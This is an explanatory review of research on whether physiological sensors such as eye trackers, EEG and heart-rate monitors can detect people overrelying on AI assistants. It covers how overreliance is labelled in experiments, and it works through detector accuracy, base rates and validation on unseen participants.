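# Whether physiological measures can detect overreliance on AI assistants

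## Trust, reliance and the signals recorded from the body

Overreliance on an AI assistant means accepting or acting on output that is wrong, or that the person should have checked first. It matters wherever an organisation uses AI to search, draft or diagnose and relies on a human to catch the mistakes. Psychologists have studied the same failure in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators for decades, mostly by observing their behaviour and asking how much they trust the machine. A smaller body of research looks for signs of trust and reliance in eye movements, pupil size, and the responses of the brain, skin and heart. If these signs were dependable, a sensor could warn of overreliance while a person was still working, before the error went any further.

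In 2025, West Midlands Police in Britain cited a football match that never took place, between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, in its intelligence material for a Europa League match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, due in Birmingham on 6 November. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that the chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI, then later apologised and told them that the nonexistent match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The false claim had helped to justify a ban on Maccabi's supporters, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

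It took an official inquiry by HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to find out what had happened. The inspectorate received about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. One interviewee traced the statement to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", according to the inspectorate's findings as quoted on the website Commsrisk.

If the person who ran that search had been wearing an eye tracker and a few electrodes, the eye tracker would have recorded how long they looked at the sentence about West Ham and whether they went on to look at a source or a fixture list. A browser history would have held some of the same information. The electrodes might have picked up a reaction if the claim had seemed odd to the reader. If it hadn't, the recording would probably have resembled that of someone reading a true sentence. This is a problem for the method,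 since a reader with no doubts is the most likely to let the error through.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Many later studies adopt this definition. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever the person feels about the system.

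Lee and See connect trust and reliance through a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system ("it was right yesterday") shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, for example, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour.

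In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which they blamed largely on false alarms. Lee and See give an example of misuse from the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With an AI assistant, underreliance (disuse) means rejecting or ignoring correct output.

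Overreliance includes more than accepting wrong answers. Someone who copies an unchecked Copilot answer about a past football match into an intelligence file has relied too heavily on it, even if the match happens to be real. Researchers who count only accepted errors will miss such people. Several formulas have been proposed for scoring appropriate reliance.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Good calibration is not enough on its own to prevent overreliance. Suppose an assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a user trusts it to exactly that degree. If the user therefore accepts every answer, they accept five wrong ones even though their trust is well calibrated.

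The user lacks a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Two of Lee and See's terms come closer to describing this ability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the system as a whole. A police analyst whose trust had high specificity might let Copilot summarise a document without relying on it for facts about a fixture.

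Two more terms describe how people come to overrely. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. The concepts overlap, and a single mistake can involve both, but they should produce different sensor readings. Where checking means looking at something, an eye tracker can in principle record when a complacent user fails to check. But a doctor with automation bias may look at all the evidence on the screen and still side with the software, so her eye movements could show nothing wrong.

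### What questionnaires miss

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed the methods researchers had used up to mid-2020. They counted thirty, although their tables list 29: sixteen self-report measures, nine behavioural ones (such as how often a person agrees with the system or double-checks it) and four physiological ones. The most common method was a scale that researchers had made up for their own experiment, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. The most popular published questionnaire was a 12-item checklist from 2000, which later work found to be skewed towards positive answers.

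Kohn and colleagues note that a questionnaire interrupts the task, which can change how people do it. Researchers therefore either ask rarely and miss much of the change in trust between questionnaires, or wait until the end and depend on the participant's memory. Some have tried quicker methods, such as asking people at frequent intervals whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. People still have to stop and introspect, though, and may not be good at it.

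Answers to trust questionnaires also predict behaviour weakly. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested a new questionnaire on 385 people in the UK. Each participant read one description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days and self-care at home. They then read advice generated by OpenAI's o3 model, chose again, and filled in the new questionnaire and several older ones. For 146 people, the advice differed from their first choice, so they could change their choice to follow it.

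Among those 146, the trust items of the new scale correlated 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation. The correlation was 0.24 for the older 12-item checklist and 0.07 for a scale of people's general propensity to trust technology. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in switching that each measure accounts for, which is about 12%, 6% and less than 1%. The new scale's lead over the checklist is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.20 to 0.49 for the new scale and 0.09 to 0.39 for the checklist).

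Even the correlation of 0.35 may overstate how closely the questionnaire tracks reliance. Participants rated their trust after making the final decision, and someone who has just followed advice has some reason to say they trusted it. But one yes-or-no decision per person is a noisy measure of reliance, which tends to lower the correlation. More importantly for detecting overreliance, Kopka and colleagues counted every switch towards the advice as reliance, whether the advice was right or wrong.

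An experiment with dermatologists tested overreliance more directly by including deliberate AI errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, the dermatologist gave a rating on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 images. They measured reliance as weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Trust, which the dermatologists rated after finishing the images, explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance.

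Küper and colleagues also tested whether trust predicted how often dermatologists stuck to a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong. As one would expect, those who trusted the AI more did so less often. They report that trust explained 21% of the variance, but that can't be right, because the test statistic printed with it (F = 10.2, with 1 and 222 degrees of freedom) implies about 4%. The 21% looks like a correlation of 0.21 that wasn't squared.

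Harm from wrong advice was uncommon in this group. In 569 cases, dermatologists were right at first and then received wrong advice. They ended up wrong in 82 of those cases (14%), or 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions. A trust score collected once, at the end, could not have identified those 82 decisions even if it had predicted reliance far better, because each dermatologist had a single score for all 24 images.

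Trust questionnaires predict reliance weakly partly because trust does not always determine whether people rely on a system. Kohn and colleagues point out that a person may distrust a system and still rely on it, for example because the workload is high. If trust and reliance do differ in this way, even a sensor that measured trust perfectly would predict reliance imperfectly, because it would still measure an attitude rather than an action. Nobody knows how large the remaining error in prediction would be.

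A detector of overreliance has to identify the moment when somebody accepts a wrong answer. An experiment may show that a physiological signal differs between a reliable machine and a faulty one, or that it rises and falls with the trust people report, but the signal could still be useless for identifying that moment.

### What each sensor records

Sensors appeal to researchers because they record continuously without requiring participants to answer questions. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews thirty years of work and describes a move from self-report towards behavioural and physiological measures, increasingly in combination. Kohn and colleagues share some of the enthusiasm but say researchers must decide in advance how a signal should change with trust and during which periods trust is relevant. Otherwise, researchers may mistake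 the effect of something else for trust.

**Gaze.** An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking, with millisecond resolution. Software identifies fixations, short periods (often about a quarter of a second) in which the eye rests on one spot, and counts and times them for each area of the screen. Researchers usually interpret frequent looks at an automated system as monitoring, and therefore as a sign of low trust.

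Strictly speaking, gaze is a behaviour, but Kohn and colleagues, like most of the field, class it as a physiological measure. They acknowledge that it serves the same purpose as recording how often people verify a machine's work. Gaze has an advantage over the other signals because looking at a source is part of checking it, whereas sweating is at best a by-product of doubt.

**Pupil size.** Most eye trackers also measure pupil size. The pupil reacts to light within a fraction of a second, and widens slightly, over roughly a second or two, when a person concentrates or becomes aroused. Researchers take this widening as a sign of mental effort, though a change in screen brightness can easily obscure it.

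Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and follows changes within milliseconds. Background activity usually hides the response to a single event, so researchers average the recordings that follow many similar events, such as seeing a machine make an error. This average is called an event-related potential, and researchers who study automation interpret some of these potentials as signs of surprise or a violated expectation. An average over dozens of errors doesn't directly measure a person's reaction to any one error.

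Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and skull and estimates changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface from the light that returns. Active brain tissue draws more oxygenated blood, but this change takes several seconds to build up, and a person may already have accepted the AI's suggestion by then. Researchers mostly treat the signal as a sign of mental effort, and some have used it to study suspicion and trust.

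**Electrodermal activity** is the change in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats, measured with electrodes that are usually placed on the hand. A response typically begins one to three seconds after its cause. It indicates arousal, and Kohn and colleagues list stress, anxiety, heavy mental workload and pleasant emotion among its causes. The electrodes get in the way of typing, so experimenters often put them on the participant's non-dominant hand.

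**Heart rate.** Chest electrodes or an optical wrist sensor can time each heartbeat. Heart rate changes over several seconds, while a usable estimate of heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, generally requires a minute or more of recording. Researchers treat a faster, more even heartbeat as a sign of stress or workload, and reason that working with a trusted machine should be less stressful.

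Kohn and colleagues highly recommend eye tracking for tasks in which people show their trust through their behavior, and would keep brain measures mainly for research into how trust works. They advise against using electrodermal activity or heart rate variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. They link both measures to perceived risk as well as to trust, so a calm reading may come from someone who trusts the assistant or from someone who thinks little depends on the answer.

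## Deciding which responses count as overreliance

To learn whether a short glance at a source or a flat skin response goes with overreliance, a researcher must compare sensor readings from decisions labelled as overreliance with readings from decisions labelled as sound. The labels must come from something other than the sensor. Everyday work seldom provides them, because nobody marks each of the AI's answers as right or wrong. Experimenters therefore choose questions whose answers they know and make the AI wrong on some of them.

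### Two reviewers who agree equally often

Agreement with the AI is the easiest response to count, but it is a bad label for overreliance because it includes accepting right answers. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two reviewers, Asha and Ben, each agree with it 85 times. Asha accepts all 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 65 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones. If overreliance is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, Asha's rate is 25% and Ben's is 100%. Because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one, Asha makes 95 correct decisions. Ben makes 65, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting every answer.

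*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three possible tests for excessive reliance. One is whether a person accepts more answers than the system gets right. Asha and Ben both rely too much by this test, since each accepts 85 answers and the system gets 80 right, so the test doesn't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Another is whether the person accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Only Ben relies too much by this test, because he accepts 100% of the wrong answers and 81% of the right ones, while Asha accepts 25% of the wrong answers and 100% of the right ones.

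The remaining test uses only cases where the advice could change the outcome. It compares two rates: how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right on their own, and how often they accept right advice when they would have been wrong on their own. The tallies for Asha and Ben are not enough for this test because they don't include what either reviewer would have answered without the AI.

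### A first answer, advice and a final answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get the missing information from a design that psychologists had long used to study how people use advice from others. The participant first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps the first answer or changes it. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews so that its advice was right on eight and wrong on eight.

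When a question has two possible answers, a person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can combine in eight ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists these combinations alongside an older scheme that uses only the advice and the final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Label from all three steps | Label without the first answer |
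|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | Appropriate reliance |
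| Right | Right | Right | None | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | Underreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four labelled outcomes into two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often people fix a wrong first answer when the AI gives correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the AI gives wrong advice. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 gives the rate of overreliance, which is how often people abandon a correct first answer after wrong advice.

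When participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time if it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong answers 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right ones. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest that they could not. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI did somewhat better, switching 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.6% when it was wrong.

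High self-reliance can also come from ignoring the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two AI tools for 60 cases apiece, and each tool was wrong in half of them. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue. Average relative self-reliance was higher with the dengue-heavy tool than with the balanced one (0.75 against 0.58), but relative AI reliance was much lower (0.12 against 0.55). People using the dengue-heavy tool gave up right answers after wrong advice 25% of the time, about twice as often as they corrected wrong answers after right advice. By the test that compares these two rates, they overrelied on the tool, even though they mostly ignored it.

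### Cases the design cannot label

When a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, a researcher can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or held the same opinion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave these cases out of both ratios. Yet people may be least careful when the AI agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. An eye tracker might catch someone skimming the AI's reasons in such a case, but the two-stage design gives researchers no label to check that measurement against.

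The older scheme does label some of these cases. If the person and the AI make the same mistake and the person keeps that answer, it counts as overreliance, although the person would have been wrong anyway. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older scheme and ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues. Two studies can therefore report rates of "overreliance" that count different events. When there are three or more possible answers, neither ratio includes people who switch from one wrong answer to another on the AI's advice. For example, if a patient has a cold, someone who changes their diagnosis from influenza to dengue because of the AI has followed bad advice but is not counted.

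Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that much real work has no such step. The person who searched Copilot for past fixtures presumably had no first answer. This matters for sensor research because people who have just given an answer may read the advice differently, and react to it differently, from people who haven't. The alternative is to show the advice straight away and count every wrong answer that people accept. This is closer to how people use assistants, but it mixes people whom the AI misled with people who would have made the same mistake alone.

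The two-stage design also yields few cases of overreliance. In the hotel experiment, each person received wrong advice eight times. If participants were initially right on 55.5% of those reviews, as they were across all 16, each had about 4.4 chances to overrely and did so about 1.2 times. That is very little data for learning what overreliance looks like in one person's pupils or heartbeat. Küper and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists yielded even fewer cases, with about 0.4 harmful changes of mind per doctor.

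Where the answer is a number, researchers can use weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70, the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. The result also doesn't show whether the person was right to change their estimate. If the true value is 60, the advice was 20 too high, but following it most of the way still reduced the person's error from 20 to 10. To use weight of advice to label overreliance, a researcher has to know the true value and decide beforehand how much harm from the advice counts as overreliance.

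### Willingness to follow and ability to discriminate

People can become more willing to follow an AI without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each price from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. The researchers chose listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the combined verdict. The other groups also saw the separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

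| What participants saw | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The gap between how often people follow right verdicts and how often they follow wrong ones measures how well they tell the two apart. It rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points, while both rates rose by eight points or more. Accuracy improved because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues had shown in theory that this can happen, and they warn against judging an intervention by accuracy alone. Even the more accurate group fell short of the 75% it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

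Much of the persuasion came from agreement between the photograph and specification verdicts. Mishra and colleagues had made this agreement uninformative, since the combined verdict was right in 75% of cases whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Showing the separate verdicts cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25% when the two agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. Estimates of how often people rejected wrong advice are rough because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. That rate did not differ significantly across all four groups (p = 0.218), although showing the separate verdicts did reduce it when the researchers pooled the groups with and without explanations (p = 0.040).

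Mishra and colleagues didn't collect first answers, so nobody can compute relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance from their data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a related trade-off from a two-stage experiment. Explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (higher relative AI reliance) than explanations based on features of the case did, but also to give up more of their own right answers (lower relative self-reliance) than no explanation did.

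In the car experiment, a physiological measure of willingness to follow the AI would have risen with the extra information, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong.

### Predicting the decision instead of the trust

Researchers also have to choose what a sensor should predict. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) argue that sensors should predict a person's decision to use automation rather than their trust in it, because the two don't always match. Some operators have reported high trust in a machine but chosen to work manually, and others have used a poor machine despite reporting low trust in it.

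Behaviour is easier to observe than trust, but once someone has accepted a bad answer, it is too late to prevent the mistake. Drnec and colleagues therefore focus on the decision that precedes the action. They argue that intentional actions follow decisions, and that decisions unfold in fairly regular ways that researchers can partly measure. Before a choice, people look at the evidence, their skin conductance may rise, and the pattern of activity in their brain changes. A system that recognised this sequence early enough could intervene before the person acted.

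The paper by Drnec and colleagues is a review that proposes hypotheses, and much of its evidence comes from simple laboratory choices. The EEG changes it describes precede a decision by only hundreds of milliseconds, which they concede is of limited use. Brain scans have shown signs of a choice up to seven seconds before the person was aware of making it, but the volunteers lay still in a scanner and chose between two buttons or two kinds of sum, with nothing at stake.

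Better timing would not solve the whole problem, because a person can make the same decision to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. A perfect predictor of acceptance would raise 85 alarms each for Asha and Ben, but 80 of Asha's and 65 of Ben's would be for correct answers. Drnec and colleagues also limit their argument to intentional behaviour, which may exclude complacency. Someone who never thinks of checking a source may not have made a decision that a sensor could detect.

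There are still reasons to measure trust. Kohn and colleagues argue that accurate measures of it give context to people's behaviour and help designers. Two people may accept the same wrong answer, one because she believes the assistant is reliable and the other because his deadline is five minutes away. Showing the assistant's error rate might help her but would probably do little for him. Attitudes also help predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. That accounts for only about 18% of the variation, though this is more than the trust questionnaires accounted for in Kopka and colleagues' health experiment. People's decisions are therefore a better target for validating a detector, and trust scores are most useful for explaining those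 decisions.

### Work with no single right answer

People also use AI assistants to write code, draft reports and think through personal problems, where a researcher can't simply mark the final answer right or wrong. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of such work a person hands to the AI. Their software records keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots and turns them into a list of steps. A language model then picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the real list has n steps and the imagined one has m, the score is:

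Offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Say a developer builds a small website in ten steps, one of which is asking an AI for a login page. If an average person would need six steps to write that page, building the site without AI would take 15 steps. The score is (15 − 10) ÷ 15, or 0.33, so the AI saved a third of the steps.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when time is short, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Padmakumar and colleagues report a 43% increase, although these averages imply 46%. The share of AI-written code that developers kept also differed in the expected direction,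 but less clearly (p = 0.072), and ratings of mental effort were almost the same in both groups.

Whether the imagined steps improve on simpler counts is less certain. The plain proportion of steps that involved AI also differed between the groups, at 16.4% under the short deadline and 9.7% under the long one (p = 0.03). And the imagined steps rest on a language model's predictions of what an average person would have done, though human raters found more than 85% of a sample of these predictions at least plausible.

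A high score doesn't prove overreliance, because the calculation doesn't account for whether the AI's work was right or whether the developer checked it. A developer who hands over a routine task and tests the result thoroughly may have used the AI well. To judge whether reliance was harmful, Padmakumar and colleagues asked participants ten questions about how their own code worked. Across all participants, higher scores correlated only weakly with lower understanding (−0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a cluster of participants (about 30%) who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Some of them had used the AI to build features they didn't know how to write themselves, and one described planning the work back and forth with it. Because the researchers identified the cluster after seeing the results, the stronger correlation needs to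 be confirmed with new participants.

Poor understanding of one's code is a different failure from accepting a wrong answer, and a detector that works for one may not work for the other. In many open-ended tasks, a researcher can still label the parts that have right answers. For example, deciding whether to ban visiting supporters from a football match requires judgement, but whether Maccabi Tel Aviv once played West Ham is a factual question. An experimenter could plant a false fixture in an AI-written briefing, check whether the writer keeps it in the final document, and log whether the writer opened a fixture list.

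## Testing whether a signal detects overreliance

Researchers can plant an error in the assistant's output and record whether the person accepts it, which gives them a firm basis for testing whether a sensor's readings detect overreliance. Many studies of trust and physiology never compare readings with such a record, so their results support only weaker claims.

### Four claims of rising strength

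Studies in this field make four kinds of claim. Each row of the table demands more evidence than the row above it.

| Claim | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| The signal differs between conditions | Average readings differ between, say, people using a reliable system and people using a faulty one |
| The signal correlates with stated trust | Readings rise and fall with people's answers to a question about trust |
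| The signal predicts reliance | Readings forecast whether a person will accept the output |
| The signal detects overreliance | Readings pick out the wrong outputs that a person accepts, in people the model has never seen |

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* supports the two weakest claims. It examined event-related potentials during a simple visual task in which a model made some errors. One brain response tracked whether people noticed the errors. Another tracked how reliable the model was and correlated with the trust people reported. Neither result shows that the recording could reveal an error someone had missed, because a missed error may leave the same weak response as a correct answer.

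Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, recorded EEG while people supervised a simulated satellite system and rated their trust in it every 30 seconds. Their model's estimates correlated more closely with those ratings than the estimates of two simpler models did. However, the ratings measure an attitude, and Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) report in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that the link between trust ratings and behaviour can vary widely in strength.

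A sensor that tracks trust closely may still predict behaviour poorly, as a rough calculation shows. In Kopka and colleagues' health experiment, stated trust correlated 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation. If a sensor correlated 0.8 with stated trust and had no other connection with behaviour, it would correlate only 0.28 (0.8 × 0.35) with switching and account for about 8% of the variation.

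A sensor that directly predicts reliance avoids this loss, but it also flags the right answers that people accept, as the example of Asha and Ben showed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

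### Counting the alarms

Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and accepts 40 of the wrong ones. A detector of overreliance should catch those 40. The other 960 are the 900 correct outputs and the 60 wrong ones the reviewer rejected.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of other cases that don't. If a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the counts look like this:

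| | Wrong output accepted | All other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 | 224 |
| No alarm | 8 | 768 | 776 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 32 out of 224, or 14%. The other six alarms in seven are false because the right-hand column has 24 times as many cases as the left, and the detector makes errors at the same rate in both.

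Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. This detector is right in 800 cases (80%). A detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 960 (96%) but would miss every case of overreliance. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that accuracy alone is insufficient, particularly when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

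The same detector can look far better in a laboratory experiment. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the AI was wrong half the time. If people accept 40% of the wrong answers, 200 of every 1,000 decisions involve overreliance. A detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity then raises 160 correct alarms and 160 false ones. Its positive predictive value is 50%, compared with 14% in the workplace example.

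Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as overreliance. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random case of overreliance scores higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

To turn an AUC into a number of alarms, one needs an assumption about how the scores are spread. The standard equal-variance normal model assumes that scores for both kinds of case follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then:

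Distance = √2 × (the point below which a share of a standard bell curve equal to the AUC lies)

For an AUC of 0.60, that point is 0.253, so the distance is 0.36 standard deviations. To keep the false-alarm rate at 20%, the threshold must sit 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the false cases. This puts it 0.48 above the centre of the true cases, so about 31% of them score above it. The detector catches about 13 of the 40 accepted errors and raises 192 false alarms. About 6% of its alarms are correct, compared with 4% if outputs were picked at random.

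A difference of 0.36 standard deviations between two groups of 100 people, with one reading per person, would give a p-value of about 0.01. Researchers could truthfully report that the signal differs between conditions, even though it would be nearly useless for deciding which outputs to check again.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having, depending on what happens after an alarm. If a colleague does a second check after each alarm, the detector with 80% sensitivity finds 32 errors in 224 checks, while the same number of random checks would find about nine. The detector with an AUC of 0.60 finds 13 errors in about 205 checks, compared with eight from random checks. But if the alarm only makes the reviewer more suspicious, it may do harm. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an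 error as to correct one.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

To estimate how well a detector will work, researchers train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. They often divide the trials at random. When each person contributes many trials, this overstates the model's accuracy, because the model can identify people instead of detecting what they are doing.

Asha and Ben, the two reviewers from the earlier example, each saw 20 wrong answers. Asha accepted 5 and Ben accepted all 20. Suppose Asha's heart usually beats 60 times a minute and Ben's 80. A random split puts trials from both people in both the training data and the test data. A model that learns to predict acceptance whenever the heart rate is near 80 will correctly classify 35 of the 40 responses to wrong answers (all of Ben's and 15 of Asha's), or 88%, without learning anything about the moments when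 either of them accepts a wrong answer. If a careful third reviewer also has a heart rate of 80, the model will predict that she accepts everything.

A leave-one-person-out test removes this advantage. Researchers train the model on everyone except one participant, test it on that participant, and repeat this for each participant.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared random splits with splits by person, using phone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing stairs. With a random split, the model misidentified about 2% of the activities, even when the data came from only two people. On people it hadn't seen, its error was 27% with two people in the data and about 7% with all 30. Almost half of the studies they reviewed, which used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes,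 had used random splits.

*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports tests of EEG models on six datasets. The models reached very high accuracy on held-back samples from the people they had been trained on, but only chance level on new people.

Random splits also put neighbouring moments from one recording in both the training and test data. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, trials recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal, changes at the electrodes and the person's background brain state. A model can therefore match a test trial to its neighbours in the training data. This may often inflate accuracy only slightly, though. When *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a comparison of models on many fNIRS tasks, replaced shuffled trials with separate blocks of time, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage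 points on average, or 0.3 points without four outlying tasks. Both versions trained and tested models on the same people, so the result doesn't show how accurate the models would be on new people.

A study of trust shows how much can depend on the split. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people check a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The participants wore six kinds of sensor and rated their trust every 45 seconds, which produced 2,304 ratings. The researchers held back one trial in six from every session and predicted the ratings in it. They scored the predictions with Q²:

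Q² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The model's average Q² was 0.64, but it had been trained on other trials from each person, recorded on the same day. The predictions got worse when the researchers held out all of a person's data, and they acknowledge that the model is limited in predicting new people.

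Rindfuss and colleagues collected many ratings, but from only 12 people. If the claim concerns new people, that gives them only 12 independent cases, just as 600 stretches of EEG from 30 people give only 30 (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*). The study's models used 320 predictors on average, including facts such as age and personality scores that could help to identify individuals in so small a group.

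Testing a detector on the same people it was trained on is legitimate if it will be trained on each user's data before use. Saeb and colleagues accept this for personal models if the test data come from a different time than the training data. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* fits a separate model to each participant, and *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion and pulse signals, divides each participant's data by whole days. Each person supplies few examples of overreliance, as the hotel-review experiment showed, so an employer would have to plant many errors to train a personal detector. A model that works on people it wasn't trained on would not require planting errors for each new user.

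### Other causes of the same reading

Testing a model on people left out of its training won't reveal whether it relies on something irrelevant that affects everyone in the same way, such as question difficulty. An AI tends to make more mistakes on hard questions, and people tend to concentrate harder on them, which widens their pupils. A model trained on pupil size could then seem to detect when people have accepted wrong advice, when it has only detected hard questions. To rule this out, researchers can show each question with right advice to some participants and with wrong advice to others.

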